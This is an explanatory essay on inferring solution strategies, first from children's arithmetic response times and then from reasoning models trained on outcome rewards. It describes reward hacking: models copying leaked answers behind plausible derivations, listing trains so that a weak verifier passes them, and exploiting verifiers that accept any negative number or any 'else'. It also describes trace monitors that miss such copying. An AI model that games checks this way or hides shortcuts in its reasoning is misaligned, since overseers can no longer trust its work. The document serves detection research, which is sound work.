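# Telling robust reasoning strategies from shortcuts in models trained with outcome rewards

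## Why a correct answer does not show how it was reached

A child who writes 9 as the answer to 3 + 6 is right, but her answer does not show how she got it. She may have started at the larger number and counted on, "6, 7, 8, 9", a method that Siegler described in *Transitions in Strategy Choices* (1988). She may have remembered the sum, or she may have copied it from her neighbour. A teacher would mark the answer correct in all three cases, although copying from that neighbour will not help her if she sits somewhere else tomorrow.

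Language models raise the same problem. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it answers. Given a maths problem, the model may work out the answer or pick it up from elsewhere in the prompt. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) deliberately create this situation by putting the correct answer before the question, disguised as a problem number. A model that copies the number returns the same answer as one that does the maths. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares this kind of hint to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam.

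A strategy is the procedure a solver uses to get from a problem to an answer, and one solver may use several. Developmental psychologists have for decades inferred children's strategies from how long they take, which mistakes they make and what they say they did. Researchers who study reasoning models now use partly similar methods, which they particularly need because of how developers train the models.

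### What an outcome reward reinforces

The Chinese company DeepSeek described this training in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, the model wrote 16 answers, each with its own reasoning trace. A verifier, the program or model that assigns the reward, then checked the final result of each answer. For a maths problem, it compared the number in a marked box with the known solution, and for a programming problem, it ran the code on a set of test cases. The developers also rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between the right markers, but they did not constrain what the reasoning contained because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. The model's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

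An outcome reward is a reward that depends only on whether the final result passes a check. Training on outcome rewards from an automatic checker is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

DeepSeek's algorithm calculates an "advantage" for each answer by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that 8 of the 16 answers in a group are right and earn 1, while the other 8 earn 0. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every right answer has an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make the text of the right answers more probable and the text of the wrong ones less probable. If five of the right answers came from solving the problem and three from copying a leaked number, all eight still have an advantage of +1, because the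 calculation uses only the rewards, and all eight earned the same reward.

Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove more generally that any model that produces only correct outputs has already reached the maximum of the RLVR objective, however it divides its probability among them. They add that training reinforces each correct answer equally, so a strategy that produces more correct answers receives more reinforcement in total. Five solved answers, for example, have more effect than three copied ones. The gap between the more common correct strategy and the less common one therefore tends to widen as training continues. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, the probability ended up concentrated on the one that was most likely at the start. A sound strategy can disappear this way simply because the model seldom used it early on.

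There is a serious argument that outcome rewards favour sound reasoning anyway. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, call α the chance that a response with correct reasoning ends in the right answer, and β the same chance for a response with incorrect reasoning. If p is the share of responses with correct reasoning and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, then the average advantage of a correctly reasoned response is

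(1 − p)(α − β) / σ

This is positive whenever α is larger than β. That is a reasonable assumption for an ordinary maths problem, since a bad argument seldom produces the right number, but the result depends on it. The assumption can fail when the answer is leaked into the prompt and α and β are instead the success rates of solving and copying. If copying succeeds as often as solving, the advantage is zero. If the model can solve only 60% of the problems but always copies correctly, the advantage is negative, and training pushes the model away from solving. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) go further in *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, arguing on theoretical grounds that models trained on outcome rewards lean towards the simpler shortcut whenever the training data allow one.

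Wen and colleagues used a second model to grade reasoning traces. They found that a model trained with RLVR reached a right answer with correct reasoning more often than its untrained counterpart did, even when both had up to 1,024 attempts at a problem. This is good evidence that the written reasoning improved, but weaker evidence about the model's strategies, because a copied answer can come with a flawless derivation.

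Researchers still disagree about whether reasoning models are right for the right reasons. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University said that most of the time the models "probably are not learning the algorithm" behind the reasoning. He suspects they do something between pattern matching and reasoning, which he calls approximate retrieval. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, whose model had solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026, said that "the model is reasoning like a human would" and pointed to its published chain of thought, although OpenAI had released a rewritten summary rather than the original. Kambhampati does not dispute the mathematical result. Anyone with the training can check a proof line by line, whatever process produced it. The disagreement matters more when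 people see only an answer and have to decide whether to trust the model's next one.

### Short strategies and fragile strategies

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) defined a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder test conditions, which has become the usual definition. They noted that related problems occur in comparative psychology, education and linguistics. For models trained on outcome rewards, the definition can be a little narrower. A shortcut earns the reward through a gap in the verifier or a feature that merely accompanies correct answers, such as a leaked number, and fails once that gap or feature is gone. A robust strategy keeps working when features irrelevant to the problem change.

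A strategy can be quick and still robust, although the word "shortcut" suggests otherwise. Remembering that 3 + 6 is 9 takes one step, and it works just as well with a different neighbour, in a different typeface or in a story about apples. It doesn't help with 13 + 26, but a strategy can be robust without being general. In Siegler's account, remembering is children's fastest strategy and an accurate one, and they arrive at it largely by counting correctly many times, so a child who stops counting has usually made progress. Copying a leaked answer takes about as few steps as remembering a sum, but it fails as soon as the leak is gone.

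Long strategies can be fragile too. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a model that analyzed a problem correctly at first, made serious mistakes in working through the cases, and still reached the right final answer. An outcome reward gives that response full credit, but there is no reason to expect the same mistakes to cancel out when the numbers in the problem change.

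The length of a model's trace also need not match the length of its strategy. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can copy an answer and still write pages of plausible derivation around it. A reader can be wrong to take a long trace for careful work or a short one for cheating.

### The inference problem

An observer who wants to know how a solver reached an answer is estimating a probability for each candidate strategy. Write s for a strategy, a for the answer, and e for any other evidence, such as the time the solver took. Bayes' rule then gives

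P(s | a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a) / P(a, e)

Here P(s) is how often this solver uses strategy s on problems of this kind. P(a | s) is the chance that s produces answer a, and P(e | s, a) is the chance of seeing the other evidence e if the solver used s and gave a. The denominator is the same for every strategy and only makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a child counts on 50% of the time, remembers the answer 30% of the time and copies it 20% of the time, and each strategy yields 9 with a probability of 95%. Because 9 is equally likely under all three strategies, an observer who sees it learns nothing about which one the child used, and the probabilities stay at 50%, 30% and 20%.

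Suppose she also answered within a second, which happens with 10% of counted answers, 80% of remembered ones and 55% of copied ones. The probabilities become 12.5% for counting, 60% for remembering and 27.5% for copying. Counting now looks unlikely, but copying looks more likely than before. Speed distinguishes short strategies from long ones, so an observer worried about copying needs other evidence.

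A correct answer can even be evidence that a model didn't work through the problem. For example, a model might be equally likely to work through a problem or copy the answer, and be right 60% of the time when it does the work and always when it copies. A correct answer then lowers the probability that it did the work from 50% to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.5), or 37.5%.

The formula is simple, but its inputs are hard to estimate. For example, estimating how often copied answers come within a second requires observing solvers known to be copying, and such cases are scarce outside experiments that plant the answer. The calculation also covers only the strategies the observer has listed, so a strategy nobody has thought of gets a probability of zero, however well it would fit the evidence.

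### Where other evidence comes from

Much of the evidence on children comes from Robert Siegler, a psychologist at Teachers College, Columbia University, who studies how children learn mathematics. His work recurs because he showed that children use varied strategies and choose sensibly among them, and because he argued for observing change closely as it happens. FABBS (2017), a federation of associations in the behavioural and brain sciences, singled out these contributions when it honoured him.

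Response time helps identify a strategy because strategies differ in how many steps they take and in which problems need more steps. A child who adds by counting on from the larger number should slow down as the smaller number grows. For a model, response time is a poor guide because it depends on the hardware and on how much text the model writes. The closest equivalent is how much of its reasoning the model needed before it could give the answer, which researchers can estimate by cutting the reasoning trace short and forcing a reply.

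Errors can help identify a strategy because each strategy tends to produce its own kinds of mistake. A child who works out 8 × 4 by adding fours may add one too few or one too many and get 28 or 36, whereas a child who copies will reproduce her neighbour's mistake. The most useful problems are diagnostic items, on which different strategies lead to different answers or solution times. However, Siegler notes that children make the same kinds of mistake when they remember products as when they work them out by adding, so an answer of 36 may reflect how the child once learned the product rather than any adding she did this time.

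An observer can also ask a child how she got her answer. She may say "I counted" or "I just knew it", and she may be right, mistaken or too embarrassed to admit she copied. A model's reasoning trace looks like such a report, but the model writes it before the answer and may also use it to reach the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the model's answer depends on the trace from whether an outside reader can reach the answer from the trace. Either can be true without the other, so a derivation that a reader can verify may have played no part in producing the answer.

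Time, errors and reports all come from watching a solver work, whereas a counterfactual test intervenes. The observer changes or removes the suspected source of a shortcut and checks whether the answer stays the same. For the child, this means giving the neighbour a different worksheet. For a model with a leaked answer, Wang and colleagues replaced the leaked number with a wrong one, which they consider stricter than deleting it. A model that had been copying might still solve the problem once the leak is deleted, and the copying would go unnoticed, whereas a model that copies a wrong number makes a recognisable mistake.

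The same idea applies to gaps in a verifier. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of eastbound and westbound trains and asked for a rule that explains the difference, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A model can instead list which trains go east, and a verifier that checks only the label given to each train will accept the list. Helff and colleagues therefore renamed the trains and checked the same output again. A correct rule still passes, but a list fails because it uses the old names.

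Their test has an advantage over most counterfactual tests because it needs only one output from the model. That output is a rule, which an observer can apply to a new set of trains. An observer can't do the same with the child's answer of 9, so the child has to solve a changed problem herself, and she may well use a different strategy the second time.

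## Solution times in children's arithmetic

Counting more takes more time, and in the 1960s Guy Groen, a doctoral student at Stanford, used this to tell one way of adding from another. In *An Investigation of Some Counting Algorithms for Simple Addition Problems* (1967), he treated children's procedures like computer programs. Two programs may return the same answer to every problem, but they usually have different running times, so someone who can't see a program's code can still learn something about it by timing it.

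Groen preferred solution times to other evidence because errors reveal little about how a child reaches a right answer, and because he distrusted children's accounts of their own methods. Thinking aloud may change how a child solves the problem, a questioner may prompt the child unintentionally, and a six-year-old's account may be "totally misleading".

### Counting on from the larger number

Groen imagined a counter that can only be set to a given number and increased by one. It can add two numbers in five ways, which take different numbers of steps.

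| Procedure | Steps for 2 + 6 | Steps for 6 + 2 | Steps for 4 + 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start at zero, count both numbers | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Start at the left number, count the right | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Start at the right number, count the left | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Start at the smaller number, count the larger | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Start at the larger number, count the smaller | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If starting the counter takes *a* seconds and each step takes *b* seconds, then

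time = *a* + *b* × (number of steps)

The five procedures differ only in their number of steps, which can be calculated from the problem. In the last row, the number of steps always equals the smaller of the two numbers being added, so psychologists call this the min model. They call the procedure the min strategy, or counting on. A child who counts on should be equally fast on 2 + 6 and 6 + 2 and much slower on 4 + 5. A child who starts at zero should also be equally fast on the first two, but 4 + 5 takes her only one extra step. The three problems are therefore a small set of diagnostic items for distinguishing the two procedures.

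Groen tested 37 first graders, averaging almost seven years old, at a school near San Francisco. Their teachers had not taught them any of the five procedures. Each child saw 55 problems on slides, covering every pair of numbers with a sum of at most 9, and answered by pressing one of ten buttons. A timer measured each response to a hundredth of a second. The children went through the whole set on each of five days, and Groen treated the first day as practice. For each child and problem, he averaged the times of the correct answers. He left out answers that took ten seconds or more because he had noticed bored children turning around in their chairs to look at the experimenter.

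The min model fitted 20 of the 37 children, in the sense that their times rose with the smaller number by more than chance would explain. The model that starts at zero fitted one child best, and none of the five fitted the other 16. When Groen pooled the 20 children, their times followed the equation

time = 2.53 + 0.34 × (smaller number) seconds

which explained 57% of the variance between problems. The children answered ties, such as 4 + 4, faster than this equation predicts. Groen assumed that they knew the ties by heart and needed no steps for them. With that change, the model explained 76% of the variance and the slope became 0.41 seconds per step.

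Groen and J. M. Parkman made the min model famous in *A Chronometric Analysis of Simple Addition* (1972). That paper's first graders did the same task as in the 1967 report and had the same slope, 410 milliseconds per step, according to *On the problem-size effect in small additions* (Barrouillet and Thevenot, 2013). The 1967 and 1972 reports therefore probably describe the same experiment.

The figures of 57% and 76% overstate the model's fit, since they come from children whom Groen had selected because the model fitted them. For those 20 children individually, the model explained between 12% and 52% of the variance before the change for ties. Groen concluded only that a large majority of the children used the procedure on some problems.

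By Siegler's account, other psychologists went further and accepted for the next 15 years that first and second graders consistently add by counting on. They had a good deal of support, since the predicted line appeared in the data for groups and for individual children, in Europe and North America, and in ordinary and special education.

### How averages can hide a mixture of strategies

In *The Perils of Averaging Data over Strategies* (1987), Siegler timed young children on simple addition, as others had done, but also asked them how they had solved each problem. Averaged over all trials, the times again rose in a straight line with the smaller number, which by itself would have led him to the usual conclusion. But the children reported counting on for only 36% of trials. They described five approaches in all, including counting from one and remembering the answer, and most children reported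 using at least three.

How can a model fit the data so well if it is wrong about nearly two thirds of the trials? Take an invented child who remembers the answer half the time and counts on the other half, whatever the numbers are. Remembering takes 2 seconds, and counting on takes 2 + *m* seconds, where *m* is the smaller number. Her average time is

½ × 2 + ½ × (2 + *m*) = 2 + 0.5*m*

The child counts on only half the time and takes one second per step, but her average times fall exactly on a straight line. A researcher who fits the min model to these averages will explain 100% of their variance and wrongly conclude that the child always counts on, at half a second per step.

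More generally, if a child counts on in a share *p* of trials and each step takes *b* seconds, the slope of her average times is *p* × *b*, so the averages can't separate *p* from *b*. Groen's slope of 0.41 seconds fits children who always count on, at 0.41 seconds per step, as well as it fits children who count on in half of trials, at 0.82 seconds per step.

The mixture can vary between problems. Suppose the child remembers small sums more often, so that she counts on for 25% of problems when *m* is 1, 50% when it is 2, 75% when it is 3 and all of them when it is 4. Her averages are 2.25, 3, 4.25 and 6 seconds, which lie on a curve. A straight line still explains 97% of their variance, so few researchers would suspect a problem. Its slope is 1.25 seconds per step, so this time she seems to count more slowly than she really does.

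In a pilot study with 30 first graders, *Counting Models for Performance Data Addition Facts*, Suppes and Groen (1967) had already warned that different children might use different procedures. Groen's larger study dealt with this by fitting each child's data separately. This avoids mixing data from children who use different strategies, but it doesn't separate the strategies of a child who uses several, as most of the children Siegler studied did.

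In the first version of the example, the mixture would be visible in the raw times. When *m* is 4, half of the child's answers take 2 seconds and half take 6, and none take close to the average of 4. If she always solved the problem by counting on, at half a second per step, her answers would cluster around 4 seconds. Real children's times vary a lot, so seeing two clusters would require many observations of the same child on the same problem, and Groen had at most four.

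Siegler sorted the trials by the strategy each child reported using. On trials where children reported counting on, the min model explained 86% of the variance in solution times, more than in his pooled data or in earlier studies. For every other reported strategy, it explained less than 40%.

This result undermines the averages and also supports the children's reports. If the children had made up their reports, each group of trials would have contained about the same mix of strategies, and the model would have fitted all the groups about equally well. Some individual reports could still have been wrong.

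Siegler extended the warning to subtraction in *Hazards of Mental Chronometry* (1989), mental chronometry being the practice of inferring mental steps from response times. Earlier researchers had timed second and fourth graders on subtraction and inferred that they counted, either down from the larger number or up from the smaller one. Here averaging can do something worse than exaggerate how often children use a real strategy. Imagine a class in which half of the children always count down and half always count up. For 9 − 2, the first half need 2 steps and the second half need 7, an average of 4.5. For 9 − 6 they need 6 and 3, which is again 4.5. In general, for *m* − *n*, the average is

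½ × *n* + ½ × (*m* − *n*) = *m* / 2

The class's average solution times fall exactly on a straight line that depends only on the larger number, not on the number being subtracted. A researcher might conclude that the children count out the whole of the larger number, but no child in the class works that way.

### Why a child's own choices bias the comparison

Average solution times give a biased comparison of strategies because children don't assign strategies to problems at random. A strategy looks fast if children use it only on easy problems.

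In Siegler's example, kindergartners and first graders count on more often for 9 + 1 and count from one more often for 5 + 5. This is sensible because young children find each count harder when they start from a number other than one, and counting on needs a tenth as many counts as counting from one for 9 + 1 but half as many for 5 + 5. As a made-up illustration, each count might take 0.5 seconds when a child starts from one and 1 second when she counts on.

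| Strategy | Time for 9 + 1 | Time for 5 + 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting from one | 5 s | 5 s | 5 s |
| Counting on | 1 s | 5 s | 3 s |

If a child always counts on for 9 + 1 and always counts from one for 5 + 5, she might take 1 second on the first problem and 5 seconds on the second. Counting on would save her an average of 2 seconds across the two problems, and nothing on 5 + 5, but comparing her times makes the saving look like 4 seconds. A strategy that is slower on every problem can even have a lower average time if the child uses it mostly on easier problems.

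Siegler and Patrick Lemaire introduced the choice/no-choice method as a remedy in 1997. Participants solve one round of problems however they like. In each further round, they must use one assigned strategy on every problem. These restricted rounds fill in every cell of a table like the one above, including those that free choice leaves empty. *Strengths and Weaknesses of the Choice/No-Choice Method in Research on Strategy Use*, a review written about a decade later, describes the method's purpose as getting unbiased estimates of how well strategies perform.

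Researchers can then check whether each person in the free round chose the strategy that works best for her on each problem. The restricted rounds also show how long each strategy takes a given solver, which researchers need to know to infer a strategy from a solution time using Bayes' rule.

In *Subtraction by Addition Strategy Use in Children of Varying Mathematical Achievement Level*, Torbeyns, Peters and colleagues applied the method to a strategy in which a child solves 71 − 68 by working out what she must add to 68. Following Lemaire and Siegler, they distinguish which strategies a child has, how often she uses each, how efficiently she carries them out and how well she fits them to problems. Children seldom report subtracting by addition when researchers simply invite them to solve problems. Their choices alone can't show whether they don't know the strategy or know it and prefer another,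 but researchers can find out by asking them to use it.

The method has practical limits. Lemaire and Brun's *Age-Related Changes in Children's Strategies for Solving Two-Digit Addition Problems* found that third and fifth graders used nine strategies on sums such as 34 + 68, and a full comparison would need a restricted round for each. Children also cannot always use the strategy they are assigned. A child told to count may recall the answer before she finishes, and a child told to recall an answer cannot do so if she never learned it. Even a child who follows the instruction may be slower with a strategy she rarely uses than she would be if she had chosen it.

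### Whether adults remember or count very fast

Adults also take longer as the smaller number grows, but Groen and Parkman found an increase of only 20 milliseconds per unit, as Barrouillet and Thevenot recount. Adults counting silently take about 150 milliseconds per number, so Groen and Parkman thought 20 was far too fast for counting. They proposed instead that adults nearly always remember the answer and count on in the roughly 5% of trials where memory fails. At the children's rate of 410 milliseconds per step, counting on in 5% of trials would produce an average slope of 20.5 milliseconds, close to the observed 20. Groen and Parkman proposed this mixture of strategies for adults 15 years before Siegler proposed one for children.

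Other psychologists explain the slope by how people recall answers from memory, rather than by counting. *Developmental changes in size effects for simple tie and non-tie addition problems* (Bagnoud, Dewi and colleagues, 2021) sets out the main proposals. One is that people practise larger sums less often, so they remember them less readily. Another is that larger sums share their answers with more problems, which interfere with recall. A third is that children make more mistakes when they count further, so a larger sum may later bring several wrong answers to mind as well as the right one.

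Barrouillet and Thevenot doubted these explanations. They analysed the times of 91 French-speaking students who added pairs of numbers from 1 to 4, sums that nearly everyone in the field assumed adults know by heart. Each of the 16 problems appeared six times. Leaving out ties such as 2 + 2, the students took about 20 milliseconds longer for every unit added to the sum, and the correlation between the sum and the average time was 0.89. Even 4 + 1 took longer than 3 + 1, although there is no obvious reason why anyone would remember it less well.

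They proposed what they called a speculative hypothesis, that most adults move quickly along a mental number line. To add 3 and 2, someone would find 3 and move two places forward, without saying any numbers to herself. Twenty milliseconds per place is very fast, but they cited estimates that people can reactivate words from a list they have just heard at about 40 milliseconds per word, and the numbers from 1 to 8 are far more familiar than any such list.

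They also argued against Groen and Parkman's mixture. If occasional counting explained the slope, the smaller number should predict the times best, but its correlation with them was only 0.67. Adults in an earlier study had also reported remembering the answer more often for the larger of these sums, but under the mixture they should count at least as often on those as on the smaller ones. The second argument is fairly weak because the reports came from a different group of only 16 adults, who had solved each problem once.

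Here too, students differed in ways the averages don't show. For 15 of the 91, times hardly rose with either number, as expected if they remembered the answers. They were also the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds. Another 44 slowed down as either number grew, and they averaged 761 milliseconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot concluded that fewer than 20% of the students relied on memory. However, they counted a student as slowing down if her times rose by more than 5 milliseconds per unit, which is small compared with the variation in response times between trials. Some of the students they classified as counting may therefore have been remembering.

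Later evidence complicates both accounts. Bagnoud and colleagues, including Thevenot, timed adults and children from first to fifth grade. For sums of 8, 9 and 10, again leaving out ties, times did not rise with the sum at any age. First graders who count on would have little extra counting to do for the larger sums, because the smaller number averages 2.5 in the problems that make 8 and 3 in those that make 9 or 10 (leaving out sums with a 1, which the researchers analysed separately). In adults, the plateau is a problem for the idea that interference grows steadily with the size of the sum. It also means that running along a number line can't explain adult addition in general, though it does not directly contradict Barrouillet and Thevenot, who had limited their proposal to numbers up to 4.

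Very different theories can fit solution times well, so a good fit does not show which theory is right. *Storage and retrieval of addition facts* (Butterworth, Zorzi and colleagues, 2001) explained 71% of the variance in adults' times with a model in which people never count. They work out which number is larger, look up the answer in a memory organised by larger and smaller number, and say it. Reviewing the field, Butterworth and colleagues observed that the competing models "all fit the data reasonably well".

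Suppes and Groen recognized this difficulty from the start. They pointed out in 1967 that a child might look up answers in a mental table and, with suitable assumptions about how she scans it, behave exactly as the min model predicts. Collecting more solution times on the same problems, or measuring them more precisely, would not help to separate the two theories.

One way to test the theories is to change the task so that they predict different results. Barrouillet and Thevenot describe an experiment by Michel Fayol and Thevenot (2012) in which the operation sign appeared 150 milliseconds before the numbers. Adults solved additions and subtractions faster than when everything appeared at once, but seeing a multiplication sign early did not help them. Someone who adds by a procedure can prepare it as soon as she sees the plus sign, while someone who recalls the answer from memory has to see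 the numbers first. Seeing the sign early might also help a person narrow down which facts to search, but then it should have helped with multiplication as well.

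## Measuring how much reasoning a model's answer needed

According to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, neuroscientists at MIT compared models with people on the same problems. They counted the tokens (words and pieces of words) that each model wrote instead of timing it, because a model's response time depends so much on its hardware. The number of tokens in the reasoning trace is the obvious counterpart of a child's solution time, and several groups have tested how closely the two match.

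### Token counts and human solution times

The MIT researchers, who included Andrea Gregor de Varda and Evelina Fedorenko, compared people and models on seven types of problem, from arithmetic to puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from pairs of coloured grids. The models wrote longer traces on problems that took people longer. Hu and Wang (2026) report in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* that, for DeepSeek-R1, the correlation between human solving time and trace length averaged 0.57 across problems of the same type and was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types. The higher figure comes from only seven points, and it shows that types such as arithmetic are quick for both people and the model, while types such as the grid puzzles are slow for both.

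Other tasks give weaker or more mixed results. In *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026), 120 people chose the better of two explanations for what happened in a short story. The longer of the 160 stories took more time to read, so Arthur removed the effect of length before comparing people with models. The remaining correlation between token counts and people's times ranged from 0.23 to 0.55 across seven reasoning models, meaning that token counts explained 5% to 30% of the remaining variance in people's times. DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning training, reached a correlation of 0.20 when told to think step by step, which Arthur could not reliably distinguish from DeepSeek-R1's.

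In *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation, people took 31% longer over pairs of cases that involved the same slur than over pairs with different slurs, and six models wrote traces 51% to 306% longer. But *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used 50 items built on invented words, found no general match between token counts and human times, although the correlation was positive for OpenAI's o4-mini.

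Token counts therefore often rise with difficulty, but their correlation with human solution times does not show which procedure a model used, and Groen wanted to identify the procedure from children's solution times. Hu and Wang came closer to his approach by comparing arithmetic problems that differ in one respect, such as whether the solver has to carry a digit or add three numbers instead of two. In 47 of 48 comparisons, the models wrote more tokens for the version expected to be harder. Carrying reliably slowed people only when the problem was written in digits rather than words, and the larger of the two models showed the same pattern. This is some evidence that the models work through the steps, but part of the effect may arise simply because a problem with more numbers or digits takes more tokens to copy out.

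A match across problems can also hide a difference in how people and models spend their effort. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) compared successful and failed attempts at the same grid puzzle. People's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones. Among the models, failed attempts had longer traces than successful ones. Some people who fail seem to give up early, whereas stuck models tend to keep writing. The data contained only one attempt per model at each puzzle, so the model result compares models that solved a puzzle with models that didn't. The estimates were in the same direction for intuitive reasoning and, less clearly, for problems about relations between objects.

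### Why a long trace need not mean much reasoning

In *Anti-Length Shift*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that training on outcome rewards lengthened a model's traces even on problems it had solved on every attempt when training began. If all the answers to a problem earn a reward of 1, each reward equals the group's average, so every answer has an advantage of zero and the problem provides no training signal.

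Words such as "wait" and "however" became more common at the same time, on easy problems as well as hard ones. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learns to hesitate and check its work on hard problems, where this helps, and then does the same on easy ones. They then cut off unusually long traces during training, but only on problems the model had answered correctly every time. A small model trained this way solved 43.1% of the problems from the 2024 AIME competition, using 3,342 tokens on average. DeepScaleR-Preview, a model of the same size trained on the same problems without the cuts, solved 40.3% using 9,430 tokens, so most of the reasoning in the longer traces seems to have been unnecessary.

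Trace lengths also don't add up the way counting steps do. In Groen's equation each step takes the same time, so counting for two sums should take as long as the two counts done separately. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports an experiment in which researchers joined pairs of maths problems into 250 compound questions. If token counts measured work, the trace for each compound question should have been about as long as the two separate traces combined, but this wasn't true of any of the ten reasoning models they tested.

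Wang and colleagues, who disguised answers as problem numbers, report the strongest evidence against using trace length to detect shortcuts. They trained one model that learned to copy the leaked answers and another that had to solve the problems. The lengths of the two models' traces changed in similar ways during training, so length did not reveal the copying.

*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) proposes a measure based on the network's internal computation instead. A language model computes each token in a series of layers, and its prediction may settle in an early layer or keep changing until a late one. The measure is the proportion of tokens whose predictions settle late, and it correlates strongly with accuracy on four difficult maths and science benchmarks. However, a model that copies an answer can also be accurate, and it could in principle do a lot of computation on a derivation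 that has no effect on that answer.

### Cutting the trace short

Wang and colleagues' method, TRACE, measures how much of its reasoning trace a model needs before it can earn the reward. TRACE stands for Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation, where AUC means "area under the curve".

The researchers let the model write its whole trace, then cut the trace at several points. After each cut, they insert the markers that end the reasoning and begin the answer, which forces the model to answer immediately. For a maths problem, they sample five answers at each cut and calculate the fraction that earn the reward. For a programming problem, they sample one program at each cut and generally use the proportion of test cases it passes. They plot these estimates of the expected reward against the percentage of the trace kept, and the TRACE score is the area under the curve.

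Here is an invented example with two models and ten forced answers at each cut.

| Share of the trace kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward, model that solves | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Expected reward, model that copies | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The cuts divide the area into four strips, each 0.25 wide and as high as the average of the rewards at its two edges:

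solving: 0.25 × (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.35 + 0.75) = 0.325

copying: 0.25 × (0.85 + 0.95 + 1 + 1) = 0.95

If a model has no chance of a reward until it has written a fraction *f* of its trace, and is certain of one from then on, the area is 1 − *f*. A model would therefore score 0.95 if the answer became available after 5% of the trace, and 0.325 if it became available after about two thirds.

Wang and colleagues compare each response's score with the same model's average score before RLVR, assuming that the model had not yet learned to exploit anything. They classify a response as a shortcut if its score is above that average. If the average were 0.4, they would flag the copied response and pass the solved one.

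To test the method, the researchers planted loopholes and trained models until the models exploited them. The models were small (1.5 to 14 billion parameters) and mostly from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. In maths, the loophole was either the disguised answer or a verifier that accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution but told the model not to use it and to confess to any cheating, or the verifier accepted every program that contained the word "else".

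Wang and colleagues then used counterfactual tests to label each rewarded response as a shortcut or not. They used their wrong-number test for leaked answers, and marked the same response again with a sound verifier where the original one was faulty. They compared TRACE with a monitor, a larger language model that reads each trace and judges whether the response is genuine. The monitor had 72 billion parameters for maths and 32 billion for programming.

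They measure success with the F1 score, which combines the proportion of flagged responses that are shortcuts with the proportion of shortcuts that are flagged. A method that makes no mistakes scores 1. In one experiment, a model trained on leaked maths answers was given some problems with a leak and some without. TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1, while the monitor levelled off at around 0.7. In the programming version, TRACE scored about 0.6, which still means many mistakes, but the monitor scored less than 0.1 and was practically useless. When only about a quarter of the maths training problems contained a leak, which is more realistic, TRACE's score quickly rose above 0.8 once the model had begun to copy, and was again higher than the monitor's.

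One of their examples shows why reading the trace is unreliable. The problem asks how many irregular triangles one can form from the corners of a cube. The model calculated −20, called that clearly incorrect, and then wrote that on re-evaluation the count was 24, which was both the right answer and the leaked number. When the researchers cut the trace short, the model already answered 24, well before it had written anything that could lead to that answer. Someone reading only the full trace could take the re-evaluation for an honest correction.

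The method can also help developers who don't know what the loophole is. Wang and colleagues sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score alone and asked a language model what distinguished the groups. The model identified the number at the start of the question. This failed when they sorted by the monitor's verdicts instead.

### Doing without a verifier

TRACE needs a verifier to decide which forced answers earn the reward. Verifiers are available during RLVR, but not for many of the questions a model answers in ordinary use. *Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing each forced answer with the model's own final answer. Self-commitment latency is the fraction of the trace after which the forced answers reliably match the final one.

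Shen and colleagues tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 50 school-level maths problems, each in a plain version and a version ending with a hint that stated the correct answer. They cut each trace every 30 tokens and sampled five forced answers at each cut. The latency is the first point, as a fraction of the trace, at which at least four of the five match the final answer. The model typically needed nearly three quarters of its trace for the plain problems (median latency 0.727) and almost none of it for those with hints (0.032).

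They summarise the difference as an AUROC of 0.878. The AUROC is the chance that a method correctly ranks a randomly chosen pair of responses, one of each kind. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the method tends to rank them the wrong way round. Among the 40 problems the model got right in both versions, the AUROC rose to 0.931, so the method was not just picking out wrong answers. Shen and colleagues had expected honest reasoning to show up as backtracking, with the model moving away from its eventual answer and then returning to it, but a measure of backtracking did no better than chance.

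The experiment shows that the method can detect a hint, which is easier than detecting a shortcut. Shen and colleagues left the hint in the prompt when they forced the early answers. A model that has just read the answer can repeat it at any point, whether or not it would go on to solve the problem properly. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the method measures how early the answer is available in that context, and that an early answer is a reason for suspicion, not proof.

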